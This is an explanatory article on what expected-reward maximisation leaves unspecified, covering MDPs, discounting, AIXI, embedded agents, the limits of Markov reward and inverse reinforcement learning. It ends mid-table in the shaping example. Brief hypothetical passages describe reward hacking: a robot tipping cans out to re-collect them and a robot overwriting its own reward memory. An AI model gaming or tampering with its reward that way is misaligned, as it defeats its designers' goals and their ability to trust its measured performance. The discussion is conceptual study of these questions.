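# What expected-reward maximisation leaves unspecified about an agent's goals and identity

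## How a sequential decision problem states a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns to act by trial and error. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and it learns by changing its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, robots that walk and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots. The theory also provides a widely used definition of a goal-directed agent as something that acts to maximise the total reward it can expect over time.

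Two people can agree on every number in the formula for expected reward and still disagree about what the agent is trying to bring about, when its future ends, or which physical system the word "agent" refers to. These disagreements are easier to follow with the formula in view.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), a reward function (the rule that assigns a number to each step) and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and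 Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that matters for the future.

One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3. Suppose that when the robot searches on a low battery, the battery lasts nine times in ten, and a successful search yields two cans on average. The expected reward, or average over chance, is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. The designer chose the 3, and no fact about the office determines that a rescue is as bad as losing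 three cans.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and it may involve chance. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, usually discounted. The agent's objective is the policy with the largest expected return:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

The value function of a policy gives this expected return for each state the agent might start from.

A corridor of three cells illustrates the formula. The agent starts in the left cell and can step left or right. Stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. Stepping into the left wall gives a reward of 1, stepping into the right wall gives 2, and every other step gives 0. Two possible policies are to always go left and to always go right.

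| Policy | r₀ | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ and after | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 each step | 10 | 2 |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 each step | 16.2 | 1 |

With γ = 0.9, going left gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Going right gives no reward for two steps and then 2 per step, so the return is 2 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 2 × 0.81/0.1 = 16.2. The value function of the second policy is 20 in the right cell, 18 in the middle and 16.2 on the left. Each value is 0.9 times the one before because moving between these cells gives no reward.

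Lowering γ to 0.5 reverses the ranking. The corridor and the payments are the same, but the best policy is now to stay put. The two policies tie where 2γ² = 1, at a γ of about 0.71. So the discount factor is part of the statement of the goal, although it looks like a technical setting. The usual reason for including it is mathematical, since without it both policies would earn an infinite total and could not be compared. The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an "effective horizon" as the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry no more than a chosen share of the total weight. For γ = 0.9 and a share of 1%, it is 44 steps.

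The other way to keep the sum finite is to divide the interaction into episodes. An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction, such as one game of chess, after which the problem starts again. Rewards within an episode can be added without a discount. The episode's length then affects which policy is best, as γ did before. In a three-step corridor episode, going left earns 3 and going right earns 2. The policies tie at four steps, and going right earns more from five steps on.

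Sutton and Barto pose a puzzle on the same point. A designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and finds that the robot never gets any better at escaping. A robot that blunders out after ten thousand steps earns the same total reward as one that walks straight to the exit, so the reward doesn't reflect the designer's wish for speed. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze would give faster escapes a higher total.

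### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which dates from 2004, makes a more ambitious claim than the examples of cans and corridors require. It holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats the idea as Sutton's, but Sutton and Barto write, in the historical remarks to their chapter, that the computer scientist Michael Littman suggested it.

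Bowling and colleagues combine the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Anyone who accepts both has to conclude that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

The textbook's case for the hypothesis rests on examples. Researchers have taught robots to walk with a reward proportional to forward motion, and a chess program can get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. These examples show that the format is flexible, but they can't show that it fits every goal. There are goals that no reward attached to single steps will capture.

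### The designer's goal, the reward function and the reward signal

The hypothesis refers to a "received" signal, and Bowling and colleagues point out that this word can be read in two ways. In the first reading, the agent can work out the reward from its own observations, and the goal is the agent's own. In the second, which often fits practical work, an outside observer supplies the reward. The goal then belongs to a designer, who uses the rewards to score an agent that may not care about that goal. The designer may also see more than the agent does. For example, an office manager who knows about the cans behind a locked door could lower the robot's score because of them, and the robot would never observe the reason.

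When the designer and the agent are separate, the goal set by the rewards can differ from what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might find ways to capture pieces and still lose the game. They advise using reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it.

The reward function also differs from the reward signal, though the textbook's notation tends to obscure this. The function is a rule, while the signal is the physical or computational event by which a number reaches the agent or its training process. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) distinguishes both from the human's utility function, which scores states of the world. In its account, the human tries to write the utility function into a reward function, and the signal is what arrives at each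 step. Even if the human writes the reward function perfectly, the signal can still differ from what the function specifies.

Suppose the owner of the can-collecting robot wants a tidy office, and the reward function assigns 1 to each can collected. The robot can score well by tipping cans out of the bin and collecting them again, which does nothing for tidiness. Now suppose the owner fixes the function, but a faulty sensor registers every can twice, so the signal delivers 2 where the function assigns 1. An engineer who says that the robot "maximises reward" could mean 1 or 2, because the symbol r in the formula can stand for either.

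### AIXI, an ideal reward maximiser

The corridor's rules were simple and known in advance. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out what the best possible agent would do if it knew nothing about its environment beforehand except that some computer program could simulate it. He named this idealised agent AIXI. Kim and Lee define it as the optimal policy in a weighted mixture of environments, which comes to this:

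AIXI = arg max over π of Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Here π is a policy, which may depend on the whole history of actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward), and ν runs over all computable environments. V(π, ν) is the expected return of π in ν, and "arg max" picks out the policy for which the sum is largest. The weight w(ν) is 2 to the power of minus the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates ν, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. As percepts come in, AIXI reweights the environments by Bayes' rule and plans with the updated mixture. The environments generate the rewards as well as the observations, so AIXI starts out uncertain about what earns reward and can learn it only from the percepts. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*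 that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting, though some can beat it in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI, but it is still a useful test case because any question about an agent's goal that remains open for AIXI cannot be settled by more computing power.

### Two boxes

Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show the agent and the environment as two boxes, with actions passing one way and percepts the other. AIXI fits this picture exactly. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes AIXI's environment as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads the agent's actions from an input tape and writes observations and rewards on an output tape. Nothing else passes between the two, so the environment cannot alter the agent's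 reasoning or stop it from running.

Majha and colleagues call this setup dualistic, and they object that real agents are part of the world they act on. AIXI, by definition, considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so, as Genewein and colleagues explain, none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. The same problem arises when the environment contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the true environment then falls outside the class that the agent considers, so analyses that assume it lies inside no longer apply. Genewein and colleagues credit Meulemans and colleagues (2025) with an extension that addresses both problems by letting the agent reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

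Practitioners draw the line between agent and environment where it suits their purpose. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. By that rule, a robot's motors and sensors are part of the environment even though they are inside the robot's body, and so are an animal's muscles. A model of driving could draw the line at the pedals, the tyres, the driver's muscles or the choice of where to go. The computation of reward is always outside the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily.

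Treating the reward as part of the environment is a sensible modelling convention, but a physical machine may not conform to it. If a robot is able to overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward, it can still do so when the model labels that cell "environment".

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the field has studied one of the boxes in detail and the other hardly at all. They ask for a canonical mathematical model of an environment, and the answer comes at once: the MDP, or one of its many variants. Then they ask for a canonical mathematical model of an agent, and find no clear answer. Someone might offer Q-learning, a popular algorithm that estimates the return from each action. Their reply is that Q-learning is one example of the logic an agent could run on, in the way that a particular maze is one example of an environment.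 They call the habit the "environment spotlight". (Their other two dogmas are the assumption that learning ends when the agent finds a solution, and the reward hypothesis, which they would keep with more attention to its limits.)

Even AIXI, a formal model of an agent, is defined as the policy that performs best across a weighted mixture of environments. The formula has no term for a body, a memory or anything else the agent might consist of. The corridor calculation likewise used the cells, the rewards and γ, and represented the agent only as a rule for stepping left or right. The total would be 16.2 whether that rule was followed by one machine, a series of replacements or several copies at once.

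The lack of an agent model causes no problem in the corridor example. Abel and colleagues want to keep the MDP and add a model of the agent. They argue that without one, researchers struggle to study the agent–environment boundary, embodiment or limited computing resources in any general way.

### What the formula leaves open

Suppose someone builds the corridor, with a small robot in it, and says that the robot maximises expected discounted reward. The 2 at the right-hand wall could stand for money, battery charge or the builder's approval, and the arithmetic would be the same. It is also unclear which event is the reward. When the robot pushes against the wall, it closes a switch, the switch sends a pulse, and the pulse changes a number in memory. As long as these events always happen together, the robot's behaviour doesn't show which one it is pursuing.

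The calculation of 16.2 also assumes a single agent with an endless future. If the builder switches the robot off after three steps and replaces it with an identical one, the formula doesn't specify whether later rewards belong in the first robot's sum. Someone also has to decide how much the distant future counts. Genewein and colleagues note that tasks without an end have no uniquely correct trade-off between early and late rewards, so even AIXI must be given a discounting scheme.

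The robot may not even be maximising the sum. The formula defines the best policy, but a learning algorithm may reach a different one. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving it exactly would have taken thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day. Practical methods therefore approximate a solution, concentrating on situations that come up often. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon played with exceptional skill, but Sutton and Barto think it may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of the game's positions, ones that never occur against experts. The same rewards for winning and losing apply in those positions. Someone who had watched only its games against experts could not have told whether the program had learned to win at backgammon or had learned something narrower that produces the same moves in those games.

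## A task that no reward on single steps can express

A reward function can easily express the goal of winning at backgammon, even if the program trained on it learns something narrower. Some other goals cannot be expressed by any reward function of the usual kind. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with only two states and two actions.

Suppose the can-collecting robot shuttles between two rooms, spending one step in each, and in each room it empties its cans into either a blue bin or a green one. The owner wants the two rooms to use different colours and doesn't care which room gets which. Of the four policies that fix one colour per room, only blue–green and green–blue are acceptable. The task has the form of an "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

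A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, which here means the room and the colour chosen in it. The robot's choices don't affect which room it visits when, so each room has the same total discounted weight under every policy. Call these weights d₁ and d₂. (With γ = 0.9 and a start in the first room, d₁ = 1 + 0.81 + … ≈ 5.26 and d₂ = 0.9 + 0.729 + … ≈ 4.74.) A policy that picks colour x in the first room and y in the second has the value

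V(x, y) = d₁ · r(1, x) + d₂ · r(2, y)

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies uses each of the four possible rewards once, and so does adding the values of the other two:

V(blue, green) + V(green, blue) = V(blue, blue) + V(green, green)

If both acceptable policies beat both others, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward ranks the policies as the owner does, whatever the value of γ.

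Even if the robot's choices affect its route, no reward on single steps can express the task, as long as the robot visits both rooms. By a standard theorem, any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in some single state. Suppose a reward ranked the acceptable policies highest. Every single change to blue–green leads to an unacceptable policy, which ranks lower, so blue–green must be optimal. By the same argument, so must green–blue. But then both colours are optimal in both rooms, which makes the unacceptable policy blue–blue optimal too. The same problem arises for an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction but may choose which.

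The owner could easily pick blue–green and reward only that. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal, provided the policy takes one fixed action in each state. A reward of 1 for the chosen action and 0 for any other is enough. But this reward is lower for green–blue, so it leaves out part of the owner's goal, which was to treat the two arrangements as equally good.

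### Sets and rankings of policies

In Abel and colleagues' description of the problem, Alice has a task in mind and Bob is a learner who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task might be a set of acceptable policies, as it is for the robot's owner. She might instead rank policies as great, good or to be avoided, leaving some pairs unranked. Or she might rank trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. A ranking of trajectories can capture a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, getting to a halfway point within twenty.

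A reward function expresses the task if the returns from the starting state agree with Alice's requirements. For a set of acceptable policies, agreement could mean that they all tie for best, or only that each beats every unacceptable policy. Suppose the robot's owner objects only to green–green. A reward of 1 for blue and 0 for green gives blue–blue a value of 10, the two mixed policies 5.26 and 4.74, and green–green 0, so each acceptable policy beats green–green. But no Markov reward makes the three acceptable policies tie for best, because the equation above implies that green–green would then tie with them.

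Abel and colleagues prove that for each of these three notions of a task, some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. The XOR task is a counterexample for all three. They also give a less interesting counterexample, in which Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies behave identically, so they earn the same return.

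Their second result is an algorithm that, for any finite environment, either finds a reward function that expresses the task or reports that none exists. It first calculates how much discounted time each relevant policy spends on each state-action pair, as d₁ and d₂ did for the two rooms. A policy's value is the sum of these weights times the rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. Linear programming can solve large systems of such inequalities efficiently. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs to compare them only with the unacceptable policies that are a single change away, because if they beat those, they also beat all the other unacceptable policies.

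The running time grows polynomially with the size of the input, but the input can be very long. An environment with 4 states and 3 actions has 81 policies that fix one action per state, and one with 20 states and 3 actions has about 3.5 billion. Alice also has to know which policies are acceptable before she starts, whereas in most applications of reinforcement learning the designer hopes the agent will find that out. If the rewards must come from a small set, such as 0 and 1, finding rewards that match a ranking of policies becomes NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

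Alice needs to know the environment too. Suppose there are two states and two actions. One action keeps Bob where he is and the other moves him to the other state, but Alice isn't sure which does which. She wants Bob to take the first action in state 1 and the second in state 2. If the first action keeps him in place, she should reward being in state 1. If it moves him, she should reward being in state 2. Each environment has a suitable reward on states, but no single reward works in both.

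To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested and ran the algorithm on each set. The default setting had an environment with four states, three actions, random transitions and γ = 0.95, and a task with two acceptable policies. They then varied six features one at a time, including the number of states, the discount factor and the randomness of the transitions. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the set of acceptable policies grew, and it fell most strikingly as the policies in the set became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to contrived examples. But people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often a designer would meet an inexpressible task in practice.

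A second experiment used the algorithm to design a reward for a well-known four-by-three grid world with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they steered at right angles to their route and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 short episodes each, Q-learning quickly found an acceptable policy under the designed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy slightly different from both acceptable ones. Abel and colleagues conclude only that the usual reward conveys a different goal, not that it is worse.

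### Preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues are uneasy about defining a goal as a set or ranking of policies, because a goal that already lists the right behaviour leaves an intelligent agent little to work out. They start instead from preferences over histories, the sequences of observations and actions that an agent might go through. Because chance plays a part, the preferences apply to lotteries, or probability distributions over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some length onward, the histories it produces are always preferable. Under this definition, the counterexample with the unreachable state no longer applies, since the two policies produce the same histories, but the XOR task is still a counterexample.

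They then ask what conditions the preferences must meet for a reward to represent them. The first four are the axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies the axiom, but someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare violates it, because being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues take the example of justice and mercy from the philosopher Ruth Chang. They also note that the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without the axiom in 1962.

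Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate must also prefer the apple to the chocolate. Bowling and colleagues regard transitivity as a requirement on any coherent goal, and they cite no one who rejects it.

Independence is the condition that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. If someone prefers an apple to a banana, they should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate. Some forms of risk-aversion break this rule. For example, an agent that scores a lottery by its average payoff minus three times its variance, a measure of spread, prefers a guaranteed 2 to a guaranteed 1. But if a coin toss decides whether it gets the prize or nothing, it prefers to play for the smaller prize, because the toss for 2 scores 1 − 3 × 1 = −2 and the toss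 for 1 scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25.

Continuity requires that if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana. A self-driving taxi that puts safety absolutely first would violate this. Arriving early for certain is better than arriving on time, but arriving early with any chance of a crash is worse, so no gamble between arriving early and crashing is exactly as good as arriving on time. Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to allow for utilities with several dimensions.

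Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented people departing from these rules. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal may be rational even if the way they pursue it is not. This means that the experiments don't refute the theory, but also that the theory covers only goals that someone can state in a rational form.

Preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the average of some utility function u, which scores whole histories. The owner of the two-room robot has such a function, for example one that gives 1 to a pass through the rooms with different colours and 0 to a pass with matching colours.

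### The fifth axiom

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need one more condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for a step t followed by the lottery A. Translated into utilities, the axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

for any lotteries A and B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step t. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but the factor can't depend on what the futures are. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether someone gets a week at the beach or a week at the office, and one of the two weeks has to wait for a day of travel. With γ = 1, this person doesn't mind which of them it is, however much they prefer the beach.

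The XOR task breaks this rule. In the second room, green is better than blue if the robot chose blue in the first room, and worse if it chose green. The first step can therefore reverse the preference between the two continuations, and multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't do that.

The main theorem says that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward represents them, together with a discount that may vary from step to step. Getting from the axioms to the reward takes only a few lines. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, let r(t) be the utility of the one-step history t, and let B be the empty history. The axiom then becomes

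u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

Applying it again to each later step gives

r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁) γ(t₂) r(t₃) + …

which is a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues have also written up the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The preferences fix the discount as well as the reward. If one can is worth 1 to the owner and two cans in a row are worth 1.9, the discount on that step is 0.9. A constant γ gives the usual discounted return, a γ of 1 gives a plain total, and a γ of 0 marks the end of an episode. The corridor example showed that changing γ can change the best policy, and here γ is part of what the owner wants.

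Bowling and colleagues built on two earlier sets of axioms. Silviu Pitis, in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), added three axioms to the original four and argued that a fixed discount can't capture every preference one might consider rational. In 2022, Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh proposed a "memoryless" axiom, which requires a preference between two futures to stay the same when the same step is added before both. Bowling and colleagues proved that, given the original four axioms, this axiom is equivalent to their own condition, except that it also allows a γ above 1, which makes later rewards count for more.

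### Several objectives, risk and possibility

It's hard to tell at a glance whether a practical task satisfies the axioms, so Skalse and Abate instead take three families of tasks and work out which tasks in each a Markov reward can express. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to put the best one first. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters.

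The first family of tasks that Skalse and Abate consider has several objectives. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that should be safe, punctual and economical. A designer could give each aim its own reward and then combine them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express the combination only if it amounts to a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, such a reward cannot express strict priorities, thresholds or rules that judge a policy by its worst score. They compare the result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

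A small example shows why no Markov reward can express the worst-score rule. Suppose that at every step the taxi can earn 1 for safety or 1 for punctuality. With γ = 0.9, always choosing safety gives totals of 10 for safety and 0 for punctuality, always choosing punctuality gives 0 and 10, and choosing at random gives 5 and 5 on average. A designer who ranks policies by their lower total puts the random policy first. But any Markov reward gives the random policy the average of the other two policies' values, so it can't rank above both.

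Constraints cause a similar problem. Suppose the taxi should carry as many passengers as possible while keeping its average energy use within an allowance. A plan that carries one passenger within the allowance is better than one that carries three but exceeds it by one unit. Now mix each plan, half and half, with a plan that carries nobody and uses one unit less than the allowance. Both mixtures stay within the allowance, so the one that includes the three-passenger plan is now better. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues, who give a similar example, conclude that such objectives don't always count as goals in their sense. That follows from their definitions, but an engineer with an energy budget could just as well take the example as a reason to reject independence.

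Such an engineer can use several reward scales and set a minimum for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) applies this method to the XOR task. In the two-room version, every use of green earns 1 on the first scale and −1 on the second, and blue earns 0 on both. An acceptable policy must total at least 2 on the first scale and at least −8 on the second. With γ = 0.9, each of the two acceptable policies scores about 5 on the first scale and about −5 on the second, so both pass. Blue–blue fails with 0 on the first scale, and green–green fails with −10 on the second. Miura proves that this method can pick out any set of policies that fix one action per state, as long as no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one. It might need as many scales as there are unacceptable policies, though.

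Skalse and Abate's second family involves risk. A cautious designer might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often model this with a utility function that flattens out as the total grows, such as the square root, which gives the certain 5 a score of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But the designer can't write a second Markov reward whose return always equals the square root of the first one's. If γ is at least 0.5 and the second reward ranks all conceivable trajectories in the same order as the first, its return must be the first one's multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Rescaling the return this way doesn't change any choice between gambles.

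The third family, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do. For example, the agent might be told to always be able to return to where it started. It needn't ever go back, so the steps it takes don't show whether it has obeyed. In a known environment, a designer could list the places with no way back and penalise entering them. A new environment would need a new list, and drawing it up would require knowledge that the agent is supposed to gain by learning.

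### Letting the reward depend on the past

The main reply to these results is that a reward need not be Markov. Given a utility function over histories, Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after a history h as the change in utility that the step brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Adding up these rewards cancels every term except the first and last utilities, so the total is the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. The first four axioms are then enough for the reward hypothesis to hold.

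The XOR task needs very little extra memory. The owner can give a reward of 1 whenever the colour differs from the one the robot just used in the other room. This reward is Markov if the state includes the last colour used. The square-root utility needs only a running total. Engineers have a general method for such cases called a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the relevant facts about the past and sets the current reward function accordingly.

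In general, though, the utility may depend on every detail of the history. If ten different things can happen at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after twenty steps, so an agent that learns from experience will almost never see the same one twice. Bowling and colleagues add that a real agent or observer, with limited memory and computing power, might be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole history.

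It also matters whether the robot itself remembers the last colour. Suppose the owner remembers it and rewards the robot accordingly, but the robot's state includes only the room. If the robot has so far chosen colours at random, blue and green have each earned a reward of 1 about half the time in each room. A method like Q-learning, which keeps an average for each action in each state, then gives both colours about the same value. The owner's rewards rank the four policies correctly, but the robot can't recover that ranking from its averages.

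A longer memory also doesn't help with goals that violate the first four axioms. An expected total of rewards, Markov or otherwise, always satisfies independence, and the agent with the variance penalty doesn't. Bowling and colleagues discuss such an agent, which first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. With a penalty of three times the variance, its best plan is to choose the opposite of what it received, which guarantees a total of 1. They trace the difficulty to the fifth axiom and note that adding the first payment to the state removes the difficulty. A reward can then make this plan optimal, but no reward can reproduce the agent's ranking of all lotteries, because the agent still prefers a coin toss for 1 to a coin toss for 2.

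*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and settles, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. Even an arbitrary score for whole trajectories can't express the goal of reaching a destination with a probability of at least one half, with no preference for a higher probability. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "eventually" and "always", judges each trajectory only as true or false, so it can't put three policies in strict order when nothing is random. The average reward per step over an unlimited future ignores anything that happens only at the beginning.

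Subramani and colleagues found no format that is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. Combining many rewards in arbitrary ways is very expressive, but their construction needs one reward for every possible transition, or 48 for an environment with four states and three actions. They suspect that the most expressive formats are impractical in general, though they did not study that trade-off.

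### Is reward enough?

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This is a claim about where abilities come from, unlike Sutton's earlier hypothesis, which was about whether reward can express every goal. An animal or machine that pursues a single reward in a rich enough world might need perception, memory, language and much else to do well.

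Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that developing general intelligence and aligning it with human interests require several rewards at once. The expressivity theorems support the claim about alignment more than the claim about intelligence. An agent doesn't need a goal like XOR to become intelligent, since pursuing a goal that a Markov reward can express might require every ability on the list. The theorems therefore don't refute Silver and colleagues' main claim. In alignment, however, the task comes from people, who do want things like strict priorities and guaranteed minimums. A designer who has to use one Markov reward for such a goal ends up with a different goal. No theorem establishes how much damage that would do, and a good approximation might be harmless in many applications.

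### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating reward as a notation. They borrow linguists' distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. Neither a reward of 7 nor a sequence such as 2, −1, 0, 4 means anything by itself. The numbers get a meaning once there are rules for adding them up and for turning the totals into a preference over policies. On this view, that preference is the meaning of the reward function, so two reward functions that lead to the same preference mean the same thing.

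A notation for goals has the advantage that its expressions can be combined. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that has learned two routes to a large cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. Averaging the routes sends the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. The notation can also affect how hard it is to plan. For example, eating out less and cooking at home more are roughly the same goal, but it's easier to start planning from a dish to cook than from a long list of restaurants to avoid.

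In these terms, the XOR result is about a meaning that one notation can't express. Abel and Ho overstate the 2021 theorem when they write that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. The theorem shows only that some environments do. In an environment with a single state, for example, a designer can express any set of acceptable policies by rewarding the acceptable actions equally and the others less.

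They also compile a table of alternative "goal languages" and compare what these can express with what Markov reward can. Some of the entries are:

| Goal language | What the agent aims for | Expressive power, according to Abel and Ho |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | The highest expected sum of rewards on single steps | The baseline |
| Average reward | The highest reward per step in the long run | Greater |
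| Risk-sensitive | A high return, with an allowance for risk | Greater |
| Constrained | The highest return on one reward, within limits on others | Greater |
| Lexicographic | Several rewards in strict order of priority | Greater |
| Satisficing | A result that is good enough | Greater |
| Temporal logic | A history that fits a formula about the order of events | Greater |
| Reward programs | A high score from a program that computes rewards | Greater |

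At least two of these, average reward and linear temporal logic, are not strictly more expressive than Markov reward. Both can express goals that Markov reward cannot, but Subramani and colleagues proved that neither can express every ranking that Markov reward can. A designer who switches to either one therefore gives up some goals to gain others.

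## One behaviour explained by many reward functions

Even when a goal has a reward function, an observer may be unable to work out which one. Suppose someone watches the robot in the corridor until they know its whole policy, which is to always go right, and then asks what its goal is. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour. Stuart Russell posed it in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) proposed three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

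Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that a reward function is more useful than a copy of the person's policy when a machine has to outperform the person it learns from or work in a new environment. Someone who knows the rewards at the walls can calculate what to do in a corridor of five cells, which a list of moves for three cells doesn't cover.

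A reward of 0 for every step explains any behaviour, because every policy then has a return of 0 and so every policy is optimal. Always going right also has less trivial explanations. If the left wall gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, going right is best for any reward above about 1.23 at the right wall, so the observer can't tell a reward of 2 from a reward of 200. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects one reward function, but the observed behaviour doesn't favour it over the others.

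### Potential-based shaping

Some reward functions are so closely related that they rank all policies in the same order. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a large family of them in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

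Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After n steps, the only term left besides the first potential is γⁿΦ(sₙ), which shrinks to zero as n grows. The return therefore changes by an amount that depends only on the starting state. The policy doesn't affect that state, so the change is the same for every policy.

In the corridor, let the potentials be 0 for the left cell, 10 for the middle and 20 for the right, with γ = 0.9.

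| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Into the left wall | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Left to middle | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Middle to right | 0 | 0 + 18 − 10 = 8 |
| Into the right wall | 2 | 2 + 18 − 20 = 0 |
| Right to middle | 0 | 0 + 9 − 20 = −11 |
| Middle to left | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

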